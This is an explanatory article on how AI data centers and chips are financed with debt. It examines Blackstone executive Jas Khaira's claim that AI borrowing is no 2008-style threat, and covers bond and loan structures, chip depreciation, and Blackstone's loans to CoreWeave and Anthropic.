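# Blackstone's Jas Khaira on AI debt and the comparison with 2008

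## Who is Jas Khaira, and what did he say about AI debt?

Jasvinder (Jas) Khaira heads the artificial intelligence investing unit of Blackstone, a New York firm that invests money for pension funds, insurers and individuals. In October 2026, at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco, Khaira argued that borrowing to build data centers is far from a 2008-style threat. Data centers are large buildings full of computers on which AI companies train and run their models. They cost so much that even very profitable technology companies now borrow to build them. Blackstone has a great deal of money in this business, because it lends heavily to data center projects and owns many of them.

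People compare AI debt with 2008 because that crisis also grew out of heavy borrowing against property, in that case American houses, which lenders had thought safe. It was also the last time losses on one kind of loan spread through the whole financial system, and governments had to rescue banks in the United States and Europe.

TechCrunch, a technology news site, runs Disrupt, an event for startup founders and their investors. The 2026 event ran from October 13 to 15, according to Moscone Center's *TechCrunch Disrupt 2026*. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* that on October 14, during the event, shares of the software and cloud company Oracle and several younger companies that rent out AI chips dropped because investors were worried about the debts of one of those younger companies, CoreWeave.

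The comparison Khaira rejected had been in the press for months. *AI boom's hidden $500B debt look eerily similar to the 2008 mortgage crisis* (Udinmwen, 2026) made it in July on a consumer technology site, which suggests the worry had spread well beyond Wall Street. Professional investors shared it. Mallaby and Patterson cite a Bank of America survey in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, a discussion for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Almost 40 percent of fund managers picked the AI spending of the biggest cloud companies as the most likely source of a panic in the debt market, though a manager who thought a panic very unlikely could still have given that answer.

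Khaira's claim that AI debt is not a "2008-style threat" rules out only a crisis of the financial system, in which banks stop lending even to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Even if he is right, a fund that lent to the wrong data center could lose most of its money, and a slump in AI investment could affect jobs, share prices and growth. When American telecom companies that had borrowed to lay fiber-optic cable went bankrupt in 2001 and 2002, their lenders lost heavily and spending on networks collapsed, but the banks stayed open.

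### Career and Blackstone N1

Khaira studied business and history at the University of California, Berkeley, and joined Blackstone in 2004. He worked on the firm's stock market listing and its purchase of GSO Capital, a lending firm that became Blackstone's credit business, according to his official Blackstone biography, *Jasvinder Khaira*. The GSO purchase closed in March 2008, the month the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, so he saw the crisis he now invokes from inside a firm that was expanding into lending. He later helped build Tactical Opportunities, a Blackstone business with a broad mandate to invest in deals that don't fit the firm's more specialized funds, and he still heads its operations in the Americas.

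Khaira's involvement with AI debt goes back at least to early 2023, when Stephen Schwarzman, Blackstone's chairman and chief executive, gathered his senior people at the firm's Manhattan headquarters to debate whether to give billions of dollars to CoreWeave, then a little-known data center developer. Campbell, in *How CoreWeave's Debt Binge Brought a Perilous Moment of Reckoning*, places Khaira at the meeting and calls him the firm's lead AI investor. Blackstone did back CoreWeave. By the time Khaira spoke at Disrupt, he had been considering whether AI hardware makes good security for a loan as part of his job for more than three years, and CoreWeave, the best-known borrower of that kind, was in the news for its debts.

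In April 2026 Blackstone promoted Khaira to head a new unit called Blackstone N1. Schwarzman and Jonathan Gray, the firm's president, announced the move in a memo to staff, as Garcia (2026) reported for WSJ Pro, a *Wall Street Journal* service. The unit is in San Francisco, and Khaira moved there from New York. The unit took over the growth-investing business of Jon Korngold, who decided to leave the firm.

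Schwarzman and Gray described N1 as a single platform for "growth, hybrid and perpetual private-equity investing" in AI and other fast-growing technology. Growth investing means buying stakes in companies that are expanding quickly. Hybrid deals combine features of lending and ownership, for example a loan that the investor can later convert into shares. Perpetual funds have no fixed date by which they must sell everything and return the money, and firms such as Blackstone often offer them to wealthy individuals. N1's main business is therefore owning companies. The name comes from "N of 1", a statistical term for a sample with one member, which Khaira uses for companies he thinks have no real equivalent.

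Other big investment firms also advertise their AI holdings, but Garcia judges that none has built as much of its strategy around AI as Blackstone has. Schwarzman told investors in April that Blackstone had more than $150 billion of data-center assets, including sites under construction, and that he believed it had become the world's largest investor in AI infrastructure. Khaira is worth listening to because a senior executive of such a firm has good information about how these loans work. But he also has an obvious reason to want others to stay calm about them, which is a reason to check his claims against independent evidence.

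### The interview on scarce computing power

Khaira explained his view of the AI boom at more length in an interview for *Market Views* (2026), a series Blackstone makes for its clients. His colleague Christine Anderson interviewed him on June 3, 2026, four months before Disrupt. He discussed demand for computing power, which the borrowers' ability to repay largely depends on, but he did not discuss debt or 2008.

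Khaira began by arguing that every industrial revolution, from electricity to the automobile to the internet, starts "at the physical layer", with power stations, roads or cables, and that the businesses that use them come later. Blackstone followed that reasoning when it went into data centers almost a decade ago, then into electric power, and more recently into chips. Khaira expects the next gains to come from companies that use AI in fields such as healthcare, finance and transport. Adoption is slow at first because of what he called very human obstacles: fitting the technology into people's work, keeping it secure and finding engineers who can install it. Blackstone had just formed a company with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to supply those engineers.

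The history is sound, but it offers little evidence on whether the people who pay for the physical layer get their money back. A technology can become as important as its backers hoped and still be a bad investment for its lenders. When Samuel Insull's network of utility companies failed under its debts in 1932, Americans kept their electricity, but Insull's investors were ruined. The fiber-optic cable of the 1990s later carried internet traffic, but for owners who had bought it cheaply out of bankruptcy.

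Khaira then said that a venture Blackstone had just launched with Google had arrived at a moment "when the key shortage is compute", the industry's word for the processing power of AI chips. By his figures, Nvidia, the dominant maker of those chips, had 80 percent of the market and kept more than 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of production. Khaira thought that such dominance "almost demands another competitor" and that Google was the most capable one. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units or TPUs, and needed a partner with buildings, electricity and operating experience to offer them more widely. Campbell reports in *Inside Blackstone's Bid to Rule Over AI Financing* that Blackstone promised to spend $5 billion on enough TPUs to draw 500 megawatts of power, and to sell the computing power through a new company.

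Some of this was salesmanship. Khaira said that Google had used TPUs for 15 years and had never commercialized them, but Google began using them in 2015 and has rented them out through its own cloud service since 2018. The new step was letting another company build a cloud business on them.

Khaira based his forecast of demand on a change in how AI companies use chips. Until recently the heaviest use was training, the long computation that produces a model. Khaira expected the money to come from inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. He said Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had huge demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Developers usually charge by the token.

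If compute is scarce, chip owners can rent out their chips at a good price and use the income to pay their lenders. So the claim bears on AI debt, even though Khaira did not make the connection in June. But a lender needs that income to last as long as the loan, which may be five years or more, and a shortage in mid-2026 is only weak evidence about the price of compute in 2030. Shortages also tend to end because people build more capacity, which they can do very quickly with borrowed money.

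### The vocabulary of debt

A company can fund a data center by selling equity, which is a share in the ownership, or by taking on debt, which it must repay with interest whether or not the project does well. Suppose a site costs $100 million, with $20 million from the owners and $80 million from lenders. If the site's value rises to $130 million, the owners' stake grows to $50 million, and the lenders are still owed $80 million. If the value drops to $70 million and the company fails, the owners lose their entire stake, and the lenders sell the site for $70 million, losing an eighth of what they lent.

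So lenders have a cushion, but no share in success beyond their interest. An owner can reasonably bet that one triumph will pay for several failures, while a lender has to care about each failure. Khaira's own unit deals mostly in ownership, where it is easier to be optimistic about AI than it is for someone who holds the debt.

Debt takes the form of loans or bonds. A loan is an agreement with one lender or a small group, who negotiate the terms and can renegotiate them if the borrower gets into difficulty. A bond is debt that the borrower divides into many equal pieces and sells to investors, who can trade them. Both have a maturity, the date on which the borrower must repay the sum it borrowed. Many companies plan to repay by borrowing again, and refinancing risk is the chance that new money will then be unavailable or too expensive. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, suggested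 that AI companies should sell fewer long-term bonds and more medium-term ones, which Mallaby found disturbing. His concern was the market for government bonds. For the AI companies, the advice would mean having to borrow again sooner.

Because bonds change hands, their prices move, and yield is the usual way of expressing the price. It is the annual return that a buyer will earn by paying today's price and collecting every promised payment. For a bond with price P, a yearly interest payment C, a final repayment F and n years to run, the yield is the rate y that satisfies

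P = C/(1+y) + C/(1+y)² + … + (C+F)/(1+y)ⁿ

A five-year bond that pays $60 in interest each year and repays $1,000 at the end yields 6 percent at a price of $1,000. If investors become nervous and will pay only $920, the yield rises to 8 percent, although the company still owes the same amount. A company that wants to sell new bonds that week will also have to offer about 8 percent, so a fall in bond prices raises the cost of financing the next data center.

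The yield on any company's debt starts from what investors could earn by lending to the US government instead. Mallaby notes that some yields on Treasury bonds, the government's own debt, have reached levels last seen in 2007. Fear about AI in particular shows up in the spread, the extra yield a company pays above the Treasury yield.

Investors fear default, which happens when the borrower misses a payment or breaks another term of the agreement. A default rarely costs the lender everything, since there is usually something to sell. The expected loss in a year is roughly p × (1 − R), where p is the chance of default in that year and R is the fraction of the loan that the lender recovers. With a 3 percent chance of default and a 40 percent recovery, the expected loss is 1.8 percent of the loan. A spread of 3 percentage points would more than cover that. This calculation is no help if many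 borrowers default together and the lenders all try to sell similar chips in the same month, because p then rises while R falls.

Rating agencies, chiefly S&P, Moody's and Fitch, grade borrowers and bonds by how likely they think repayment is. S&P and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA down to D, which means the borrower has defaulted. Grades of BBB- and above are investment grade, and those of BB+ and below are junk. The small difference in risk between BBB- and BB+ has a large practical effect, because regulations or their own rules prevent many insurers and pension funds from holding much junk.

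Blackstone is a large lender in private credit, which means loans that investment funds and insurers make directly, without a bank or the public bond market in between. These loans seldom trade, so they usually have no market price, and the lender estimates what each one is worth. Bad news can therefore take longer to show up in a loan's estimated value than in a bond's price.

Arguments about AI debt often involve two kinds of borrower. A hyperscaler is one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet or Meta, and can use its income from advertising, software or shopping to pay its lenders if a data center earns less than expected. A neocloud is a younger company, such as CoreWeave, that rents out AI computing, borrows heavily to buy the chips, and has little other income. Neoclouds have borrowed about $35 billion against their chips and other assets. Chicago Booth's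 *Money turning into pixels* describes this kind of borrowing as riskier.

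## How does debt pay for data centers and AI chips?

Companies that build data centers or buy AI chips borrow in four main ways. These differ in which company owes the money, what the lender can seize, and who has to lose money before the lender does, so the same data center failure could cost one lender nothing and another a large part of its loan.

### A hyperscaler's own bonds

The simplest method is for a hyperscaler to sell bonds in its own name. The parent company owes the money and pledges no particular building or machine as security. Meta reported $58.75 billion of such debt at the end of March 2026. If Meta missed a payment, the bondholders would have a claim on the whole company, which made a profit of $26.8 billion in the first three months of the year. An empty data center would hurt Meta's shareholders first and barely affect the bondholders.

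These bondholders have to watch a company's total debt. Oracle raised about $43 billion of debt in its 2026 financial year, and S&P cut its rating to BBB-, the last step above junk, according to the trade publication Capacity. Stronger companies have paid only slightly more than the US government to borrow. *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (Callanan and Seligson, 2025) found hyperscaler bonds that yielded only about one percentage point more than Treasuries. Howard Marks, a co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, doubted that this extra yield was enough for "30 years of technological uncertainty".

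### Construction loans and the bonds that replace them

Many data centers belong to developers, who build them and rent them out. A developer usually sets up a company for each project, and that company borrows the money. To get a loan, it needs land and a supply of electricity, and preferably a signed lease, because the lender expects to be repaid from the rent. The lender pays out the loan in stages during construction and adds the interest to the balance, because no rent is coming in yet. The land, the unfinished building and the lease secure the loan. If the project fails, the developer loses its own money before the lender loses any.

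These loans can be very large. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Blue Owl's Stack seeks a $5.9bn loan* that Stack, a developer owned by the investment firm Blue Owl, was seeking about $5.9 billion in July 2026, only months after a $2.1 billion deal. Developers may also put in very little of their own money. Private credit lenders told Callanan and Seligson that some borrowers wanted more than the full cost of construction, in one case 150 percent of it, arguing that the building would be worth more once a tenant was paying rent. Such a loan would leave the developer with none of its own money at risk.

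A half-built data center is poor security, so construction lenders want their money back within a few years. Advait Arun, who studies infrastructure finance at the Center for Public Enterprise, an American think tank, says in PREA Quarterly's *Data center financing* (2026) that a short "mini-permanent" loan usually comes first and a permanent one replaces it, with refinancing risk at each replacement. Arun also knew of at least one deal in preparation with a single loan for the whole life of the building. The tenant, a hyperscaler, had agreed to start paying rent even if the electricity connection was late and to cover any construction overruns, which are risks that a construction lender normally has to price.

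Once rent is coming in, the developer can replace the loan with bonds through securitization. It transfers one or more finished buildings and their leases to an SPV, which sells bonds to investors and pays them from the rent. The SPV usually divides the bonds into slices, called tranches, which it repays in a fixed order. Suppose, with invented figures, that an SPV sells $700 million of senior bonds, $200 million of middle-ranking bonds and $100 million of junior bonds. If tenants fail and the SPV ends up $150 million short of what it owes, the junior investors lose everything and the middle group loses $50 million. The senior investors would lose money only if the shortfall exceeded $300 million.

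This is why cautious insurers and pension funds can buy the senior tranche of a fairly risky pool. But tranching works best when the tenants' finances are unrelated. Ten data centers rented to three technology companies that all need AI to be profitable are less diversified than ten office blocks rented to lawyers, dentists and insurance brokers, so a slump in AI could cause a large shortfall all at once.

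### Loans secured on chips

A neocloud has to buy chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), before its customers start paying to use them. It signs up a customer and sets up a subsidiary to borrow the money and own the chips and the customer contract. The customer pays the subsidiary, which pays its lenders and passes what remains to the neocloud.

CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator, sets out the terms of one such loan. In May 2026 a CoreWeave subsidiary arranged to borrow up to $3.1 billion, in stages, until November 2031. The lenders have a claim on nearly everything the subsidiary owns. CoreWeave also guaranteed the debt, so they can pursue the parent if the subsidiary fails. From October 2026 the subsidiary has to pass a monthly test known as the debt service coverage ratio:

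coverage = cash available for debt payments ÷ debt payments due

The subsidiary's available cash must be at least 1.35 times the payments. At that minimum, the cash could fall by 26 percent before it was too small to meet them. CoreWeave's shareholders take losses before the lenders do.

The interest rate depends heavily on the customer. For the $3.1 billion loan, CoreWeave pays 4.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans backed by Treasuries. The customers behind that loan are two large companies without investment-grade ratings, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave's New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt*. In March 2026, CoreWeave had announced an $8.5 billion chip loan at 2.25 points above SOFR. Moody's rated that loan A3, well within investment grade, and Blackstone's credit business was the lead investor. The customer payments behind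 it come from Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026).

The cheaper loan is also the one without a guarantee from CoreWeave. Its lenders preferred Meta's contracts to a promise of repayment from CoreWeave, and later prices support their judgment. *CoreWeave*, a newsletter post by Cape Fear Advisors (2026) based on the company's filings, reports that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2031 yielded 17.9 percent on November 25, 2026. The company expected to pay 7 to 7.5 percent on its next chip loan, which Meta's payments would again support, according to the same post. Lenders on an older CoreWeave loan also distinguish between customers, advancing 90 percent against one class of contract, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75 percent against another, reportedly OpenAI's.

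A chip loan is safest when the customer contract lasts as long as the debt. The lender then hardly needs to care what an old chip is worth, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by the research firm SemiAnalysis. But in August 2026, CoreWeave's lenders agreed to a $2.6 billion loan that lasts about five years, while the customer contracts average about three, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), an announcement by CoreWeave's law firm. To pay for the last two years, CoreWeave will have to find new customers for the aging chips.

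### SPVs and Meta's Hyperion data center

In the fourth structure, an SPV buys the building or the chips, leases them to an AI company and repays its lenders from the rent. The SPV owes the debt, which is secured by the asset and the lease. The SPV's owners take losses first, then any subordinated lenders, then the senior lenders. The AI company owes rent and usually doesn't count the loan as its own debt. Apollo and Blackstone used an SPV to buy chips for Anthropic in June 2026, but the best-documented case is a building project, Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana.

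In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced that funds run by Blue Owl would own 80 percent of Hyperion and Meta would keep 20 percent. The cost was about $27 billion for the buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment, excluding the chips. Meta put in land and unfinished construction, Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta took out about $3 billion in cash.

Most of the money came from lenders. An SPV called Beignet Investor sold about $27 billion of bonds that mature in 2049, with the bond manager PIMCO as the main buyer. Fortune (2025) reported that BlackRock, another large investment firm, bought more than $3 billion of them. PE Insights' *Blue Owl and Meta close record $30bn financing*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, puts the equity at $2.5 billion. Debt therefore made up more than 90 percent of the financing, compared with 80 percent in the previous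 section's example.

Lenders accepted such a small cushion because of what Meta had promised. Meta will rent the whole campus from 2029 under four-year leases, each of which it can extend to a total of 20 years. Meta puts the rent for the initial terms at $12.31 billion, which is not nearly enough to repay the bonds. The bonds pay 6.58 percent interest, so if the SPV still owes about $27 billion when the rent starts, interest will take about $1.8 billion a year, or $7.2 billion over four years. That would leave only about $5 billion to reduce the debt, so the bondholders need Meta to renew or someone else to make up the difference.

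So Meta added a residual value guarantee, which covers the first 16 years of operation. The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it, and certain other conditions hold, it has to pay the difference between the guaranteed value and what the property is then worth. For example, if Meta left in 2033, when the guaranteed value was $25 billion and the campus was worth only $15 billion (both figures are invented), it would owe the venture $10 billion. Before the deal closed, Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that this guarantee had set off a bidding war among lenders.

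Meta took on much of the construction risk too. It will cover costs that exceed 105 percent of the budget, and it must pay full rent even if the buildings are late, in return for credits later. *Study*, a Substack post by findvalue23 that draws on S&P's rating report, describes these terms. S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta itself. According to the post, Meta pays 5.44 percent on its own long-term bonds, so the SPV pays about 1.1 percentage points more. Keeping the $27 billion debt in the SPV's name therefore adds roughly $300 million in interest in the first full year.

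American accounting rules make this possible. A company must add an SPV's debts to its own balance sheet if it has both a large stake in the SPV's gains or losses and the power to direct the activities that most affect them. Meta's stake is large. It put its maximum possible loss on Hyperion at $45.99 billion as of March 2026, which is more than the campus will cost to build because it includes the initial rent as well as the guarantee. But Meta argues that it lacks the power, because the decisions that matter most are how to find new tenants or sell the buildings if it leaves, and it doesn't control those. Its balance sheet therefore shows an investment of $2.37 billion and none of the bonds. Meta has recorded nothing for the guarantee either, because it considers a payment unlikely.

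Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this but marked it as a critical audit matter, a label for judgments that were especially hard to check. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in a capital markets magazine, argued that the deal was an unreliable template because the call was so close that another auditor might decide differently. Five months later, Meta was using a similar structure for its data center in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock was raising $12 billion of debt for the data center and would own 80 percent of it, according to *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* (Stanciuc, 2026).

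In the Hyperion deal, Blue Owl's side owes the debt, but Meta bears most of the risk that the buildings lose their value, at least until about 2045. Capacity describes these vehicles as leaving both the debt and that risk with the private partner, which is only half right for Hyperion. If Meta left, its guarantee payment would absorb the first losses, the owners' equity would absorb the next, and the bondholders would lose only after that. The bondholders' main risk is that Meta can't pay, as it would be if they had bought Meta's own bonds. The chief difference is that they have no guarantee from about 2045 to 2049.

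### A chip loan in numbers

Buildings and power lines can last for decades, but chips can't. An invented example shows how much this matters to a lender. An SPV buys $10 billion of chips with $2 billion from its owners and $8 billion from a lender. It leases the chips to an AI company and uses the rent to repay the loan, at 8 percent interest, in five equal yearly payments. For a loan L at interest rate r over n years, the yearly payment is

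payment = L × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

which here gives about $2.0 billion. In the first year $0.64 billion of that is interest, so the debt falls by only $1.36 billion. The chips lose far more than that in the same year. The table shows what happens if their value falls by 30 percent or 40 percent a year. All amounts are in billions of dollars, and the lender's loss is what it would be short if the tenant stopped paying at that point and the lender sold the chips at the value shown.

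| Payments made | Debt remaining | Chip value, falling 30% a year | Lender's loss | Chip value, falling 40% a year | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.64 | 7.00 | 0 | 6.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 5.16 | 4.90 | 0.26 | 3.60 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 3.43 | 0.14 | 2.16 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.86 | 2.40 | 0 | 1.30 | 0.56 |

If the tenant fails just after the second payment and the chips have been losing 30 percent of their value a year, the lender loses $0.26 billion, or about 5 percent of the remaining debt. At 40 percent a year, it loses $1.56 billion, or about 30 percent. The owners lose their $2 billion stake in both cases. That 10-point difference makes the lender's loss six times as large, and the lender has to estimate the rate before the chips are switched on. This loan is fully covered at every payment date only if the chips lose no more than about 28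 percent of their value a year.

The table also assumes an orderly sale. In a rushed sale, the price might be a quarter lower. Chips worth $4.9 billion on paper would then bring in about $3.7 billion, and the lender's loss in the milder case would rise from $0.26 billion to about $1.5 billion.

If the chips' manufacturer gives a residual value guarantee, promising to cover any gap between the sale price and the remaining debt, the lender loses nothing in either case. The manufacturer pays $0.26 billion at 30 percent or $1.56 billion at 40 percent. If the manufacturer caps its promise at $1 billion, the lender still loses nothing at 30 percent but loses $0.56 billion at 40 percent. The guarantee transfers the loss to the manufacturer without making the chips worth more, so the lender has to judge whether the manufacturer could pay.

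Whether the guarantor can pay depends on why the guarantee came due. Meta might leave Hyperion because it had found somewhere better, while still earning billions from advertising. A company renting chips is more likely to stop paying because demand for AI has slumped, which would also hurt the chip maker's sales. Chicago Booth makes this criticism of Broadcom's promise to cover a shortfall on the chips for Anthropic, and compares Broadcom's position to that of the bond insurers before 2008.

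### How fast do AI chips really lose value?

Nobody knows exactly how fast chips lose value, and published estimates fall on both sides of the 28 percent line. Hyperscalers generally spread the cost of a chip over five or six years in their accounts, but Arun thinks the useful life could be as short as three. In the invented example, an even decline over six years would leave the chips worth $6.7 billion after two years, well over the debt. An even decline over three years would leave them worth $3.3 billion, and the lender would lose about $1.8 billion. A chip can become outdated while it still works, partly because Nvidia brings out new designs every year.

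The resale market is too patchy to show how much value used AI chips keep. In *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, Laurent (2026) collected prices for the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. New cards with the smaller memory were listed at $10,000 to $12,000 and refurbished ones at about $7,800, while a Reddit commenter had seen used ones sell for $2,000 to $4,000. Laurent concludes that these figures don't establish a general discount for used chips. They would also be a weak basis for valuing thousands of chips at once.

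Rents are better evidence, because far more chips change hands by rental. They were falling until late 2025. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025), a vendor's blog post, describes a drop in the rent of Nvidia's H100 from $8 an hour to between $2.85 and $3.50. An index cited in the same post fell much less, though still by 23 percent, from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, so probably few customers had been paying $8.

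The price of a one-year H100 contract then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 companies in the market. Some customers were renewing two- or three-year-old contracts at the original price. In mid-October 2026, the week of Khaira's appearance at Disrupt, an index of transactions stood at $2.74 an hour and a sample of advertised rates had a median of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). These different measures don't form one series, but they suggest that a chip first sold in 2022 was earning more in its fourth year than in its third.

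Advertised rents have fallen for the oldest chips, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour, while the median for those released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The mix of chips on offer changes from month to month, so the exact figures mean little. Still, a drop of about 40 percent in two years suggests that rents eventually fall, even during a shortage.

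A chip still loses value when its rent stays steady, however. If a chip will work for six years at a constant rent, a buyer after two years gets four years of income instead of six and should pay about a third less, which is a decline of about 18 percent a year. On the evidence of 2026, H100s have probably lost value more slowly than either case in the table, and lenders who took them as security in 2023 have done well. SemiAnalysis adds that higher rents keep old chips profitable for longer. It helps arrange rentals, so it has some interest in a busy market, but the renewals it describes would be hard to explain if three-year-old chips were nearly worthless.

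## What does Blackstone stand to gain or lose from AI debt?

Blackstone was one of the lenders that took H100 chips as security in 2023. It has since lent to AI companies several more times, and it owns data center companies that borrow heavily. The table lists its main positions by date. The amounts are for whole deals unless marked otherwise, and most of the money Blackstone puts in belongs to its clients.

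| Date | Position | Blackstone's role | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | QTS, American data centers | Owner | About $10 billion |
| August 2023 | Chip loan to CoreWeave | Joint lead lender | $2.3 billion |
| May 2024 | Chip loan to CoreWeave | Joint lead lender | $7.5 billion |
| 2024 | AirTrunk, Asian and Australian data centers | Majority owner | About $16 billion |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic shares | Shareholder | $200 million (Blackstone's part) |
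| March 2026 | Chip loan to CoreWeave, repaid from Meta's contracts | Lead investor | $8.5 billion |
| May 2026 | Venture to rent out Google's TPUs | Owner | $5 billion (Blackstone's part) |
| June 2026 | Chips for Anthropic | Lender, with Apollo | $35 billion |
| October 2026 | More chips for Anthropic | Subordinated lender | $63 billion, of which Blackstone $9 billion |

### The loans to CoreWeave

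The debate that Campbell describes at Blackstone's headquarters in early 2023 resulted in a loan that August. Blackstone and Magnetar, a hedge fund firm, led a group that lent CoreWeave $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips and customer contracts. CoreWeave had almost no record as a borrower, and hardly anyone had lent against AI chips before. CoreWeave paid about 9.6 percentage points above the SOFR benchmark rate, or roughly 14 percent a year.

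The same two firms led the $7.5 billion loan of May 2024. At the time, CoreWeave paid around 6 percentage points above SOFR where its customer was investment grade, and far more where it wasn't. By March 2026, the margin was down to 2.25 points on the loan backed by Meta's contracts. The margins aren't directly comparable because Meta is a safer customer than most of those behind the earlier loans, but lenders had clearly become much more comfortable with chips as security.

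The high rates on the early loans, which looked riskiest, also protected Blackstone's clients by returning their money faster. A five-year loan at 14 percent, repaid in equal yearly payments, returns 87 percent of the original sum within three years, compared with 71 percent at 6 percent. The clients will therefore have to rely on the 2026 borrower for longer.

Blackstone has kept defending CoreWeave in public. On October 22, eight days after CoreWeave's debts pulled down shares across the sector, Jonathan Gray said on CNBC that the company's fundamentals were sound, though he accepted that financing is hard for AI cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *Blackstone COO Says CoreWeave's Fundamentals Remain Strong Amid Funding Strain* (2026). A lender with a claim on Meta's payments has less reason to worry about CoreWeave than someone who holds its unsecured bonds.

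### The data centers Blackstone owns

Blackstone bought QTS in 2021 through its infrastructure fund and its real estate funds, including BREIT, a property fund that it sells mainly to individuals. In 2024 it led the purchase of AirTrunk, which runs data centers in Australia, Japan and Southeast Asia. CPP Investments, which manages Canadian pension money, took a 12 percent stake in AirTrunk.

Here Blackstone is on the borrower's side, and its funds take the gains and the first losses. In 2025 QTS raised $3.46 billion through a securitization of ten data centers, mostly to replace older debt. If QTS stops paying, the bondholders can take those data centers but generally can't pursue the rest of the company. AirTrunk borrowed 2.25 billion Singapore dollars (about US$1.7 billion) the same year for its business in Singapore.

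An owner can do well from a deal even when its lenders don't. Blackstone bought Hilton in 2007, just before the financial crisis, for about $26 billion, most of it borrowed. Hotel bookings collapsed, and in 2010 the lenders agreed to reduce Hilton's debt while Blackstone put in another $800 million. Blackstone's investors eventually made about $14 billion. But they needed lenders who were willing to wait, and an owner that can't refinance when it needs to may lose the asset before it recovers.

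Blackstone is also an owner in the Google venture. Campbell reports $5 billion for 500 megawatts of TPUs, which looks far too low. The October deal for Anthropic comes to about $42 billion per gigawatt, including networking equipment, and at that price 500 megawatts would cost about $21 billion. Most likely, the $5 billion is the owners' stake and the venture will borrow most of the rest. If so, Blackstone has created another large borrower, which has to compete with Google's own cloud service for customers.

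### The $35 billion deal of June 2026

Anthropic wanted to rent more TPUs, which Google designs with the chip company Broadcom. In late May, Apollo and Blackstone were inviting investors into a debt deal of about $36 billion. The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026) pointed out that the debt would not be on Anthropic's balance sheet, because an SPV would owe it.

The deal closed in early June at $35 billion. Capacity's *Inside the $35bn deal* (2026) says it pays for a gigawatt of computing capacity at data centers run by Fluidstack. Apollo led the deal, with Blackstone's credit and insurance business as its partner, according to Quartz (2026). The lenders committed the money at the start but pay it out in stages over several years, according to *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026), from Apollo's law firm, Latham & Watkins.

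The debt has three layers. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*, which relies on the *Financial Times*, describes a $6 billion senior layer, a $24 billion senior layer paying 5.75 percent and a $4.5 billion junior layer paying 8.5 percent. Broadcom has promised to cover up to $29 billion of the two senior layers if Anthropic doesn't pay. The junior lenders have no such promise and earn an extra 2.75 percentage points a year for taking more risk. They will be repaid only if Anthropic keeps paying rent or the chips sell for more than the senior lenders are owed.

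Blackstone's remaining share of this debt is hard to determine. Before the deal closed, Bloomberg reported that Blackstone and Apollo meant to keep "significant portions", according to crypto.news' *Blackstone and Apollo line up 36 billion chip debt deal for Anthropic*. Bloomberg later reported, in an article carried by Communications Today, that they had sold roughly half of the debt to other investors. That leaves about $17.5 billion for Apollo, Blackstone and any banks that kept a share. If Apollo kept more than Blackstone, Blackstone's part was less than $9 billion.

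### The $63 billion deal of October 2026

Talks about a larger deal began within weeks. In August, Bloomberg reported that Blackstone had proposed lending at least $36 billion more for Anthropic's TPUs, according to SentiSense's *Blackstone Eyes $36 Billion Debt Package for Anthropic Chip Deal*. Later that month, the sum under discussion passed $60 billion, and Apollo was also in the talks, according to The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*.

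On October 16, the day after Disrupt ended, the *Financial Times* reported that Blackstone funds would put $9 billion into the deal at a yield of more than 10 percent. Five years of Anthropic's lease payments would back the debt, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic offers Blackstone double-digit yield on chip financing*, a summary of that story. The interest rate is 10 percent, and Blackstone's funds earn more because they also get fees and buy the debt at a discount, according to 金融界's *黑石被曝投资Anthropic次级债90亿美元，票息10%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The $9 billion is half of about $18 billion of subordinated debt.

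Anthropic had paid 8.5 percent for junior debt four months earlier. The increase may partly reflect higher interest rates generally and the large amount of AI debt that investors were being asked to buy. Anthropic also had a junk rating. KBRA, a smaller rating agency, had graded it BB+, one notch below investment grade, in June, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026).

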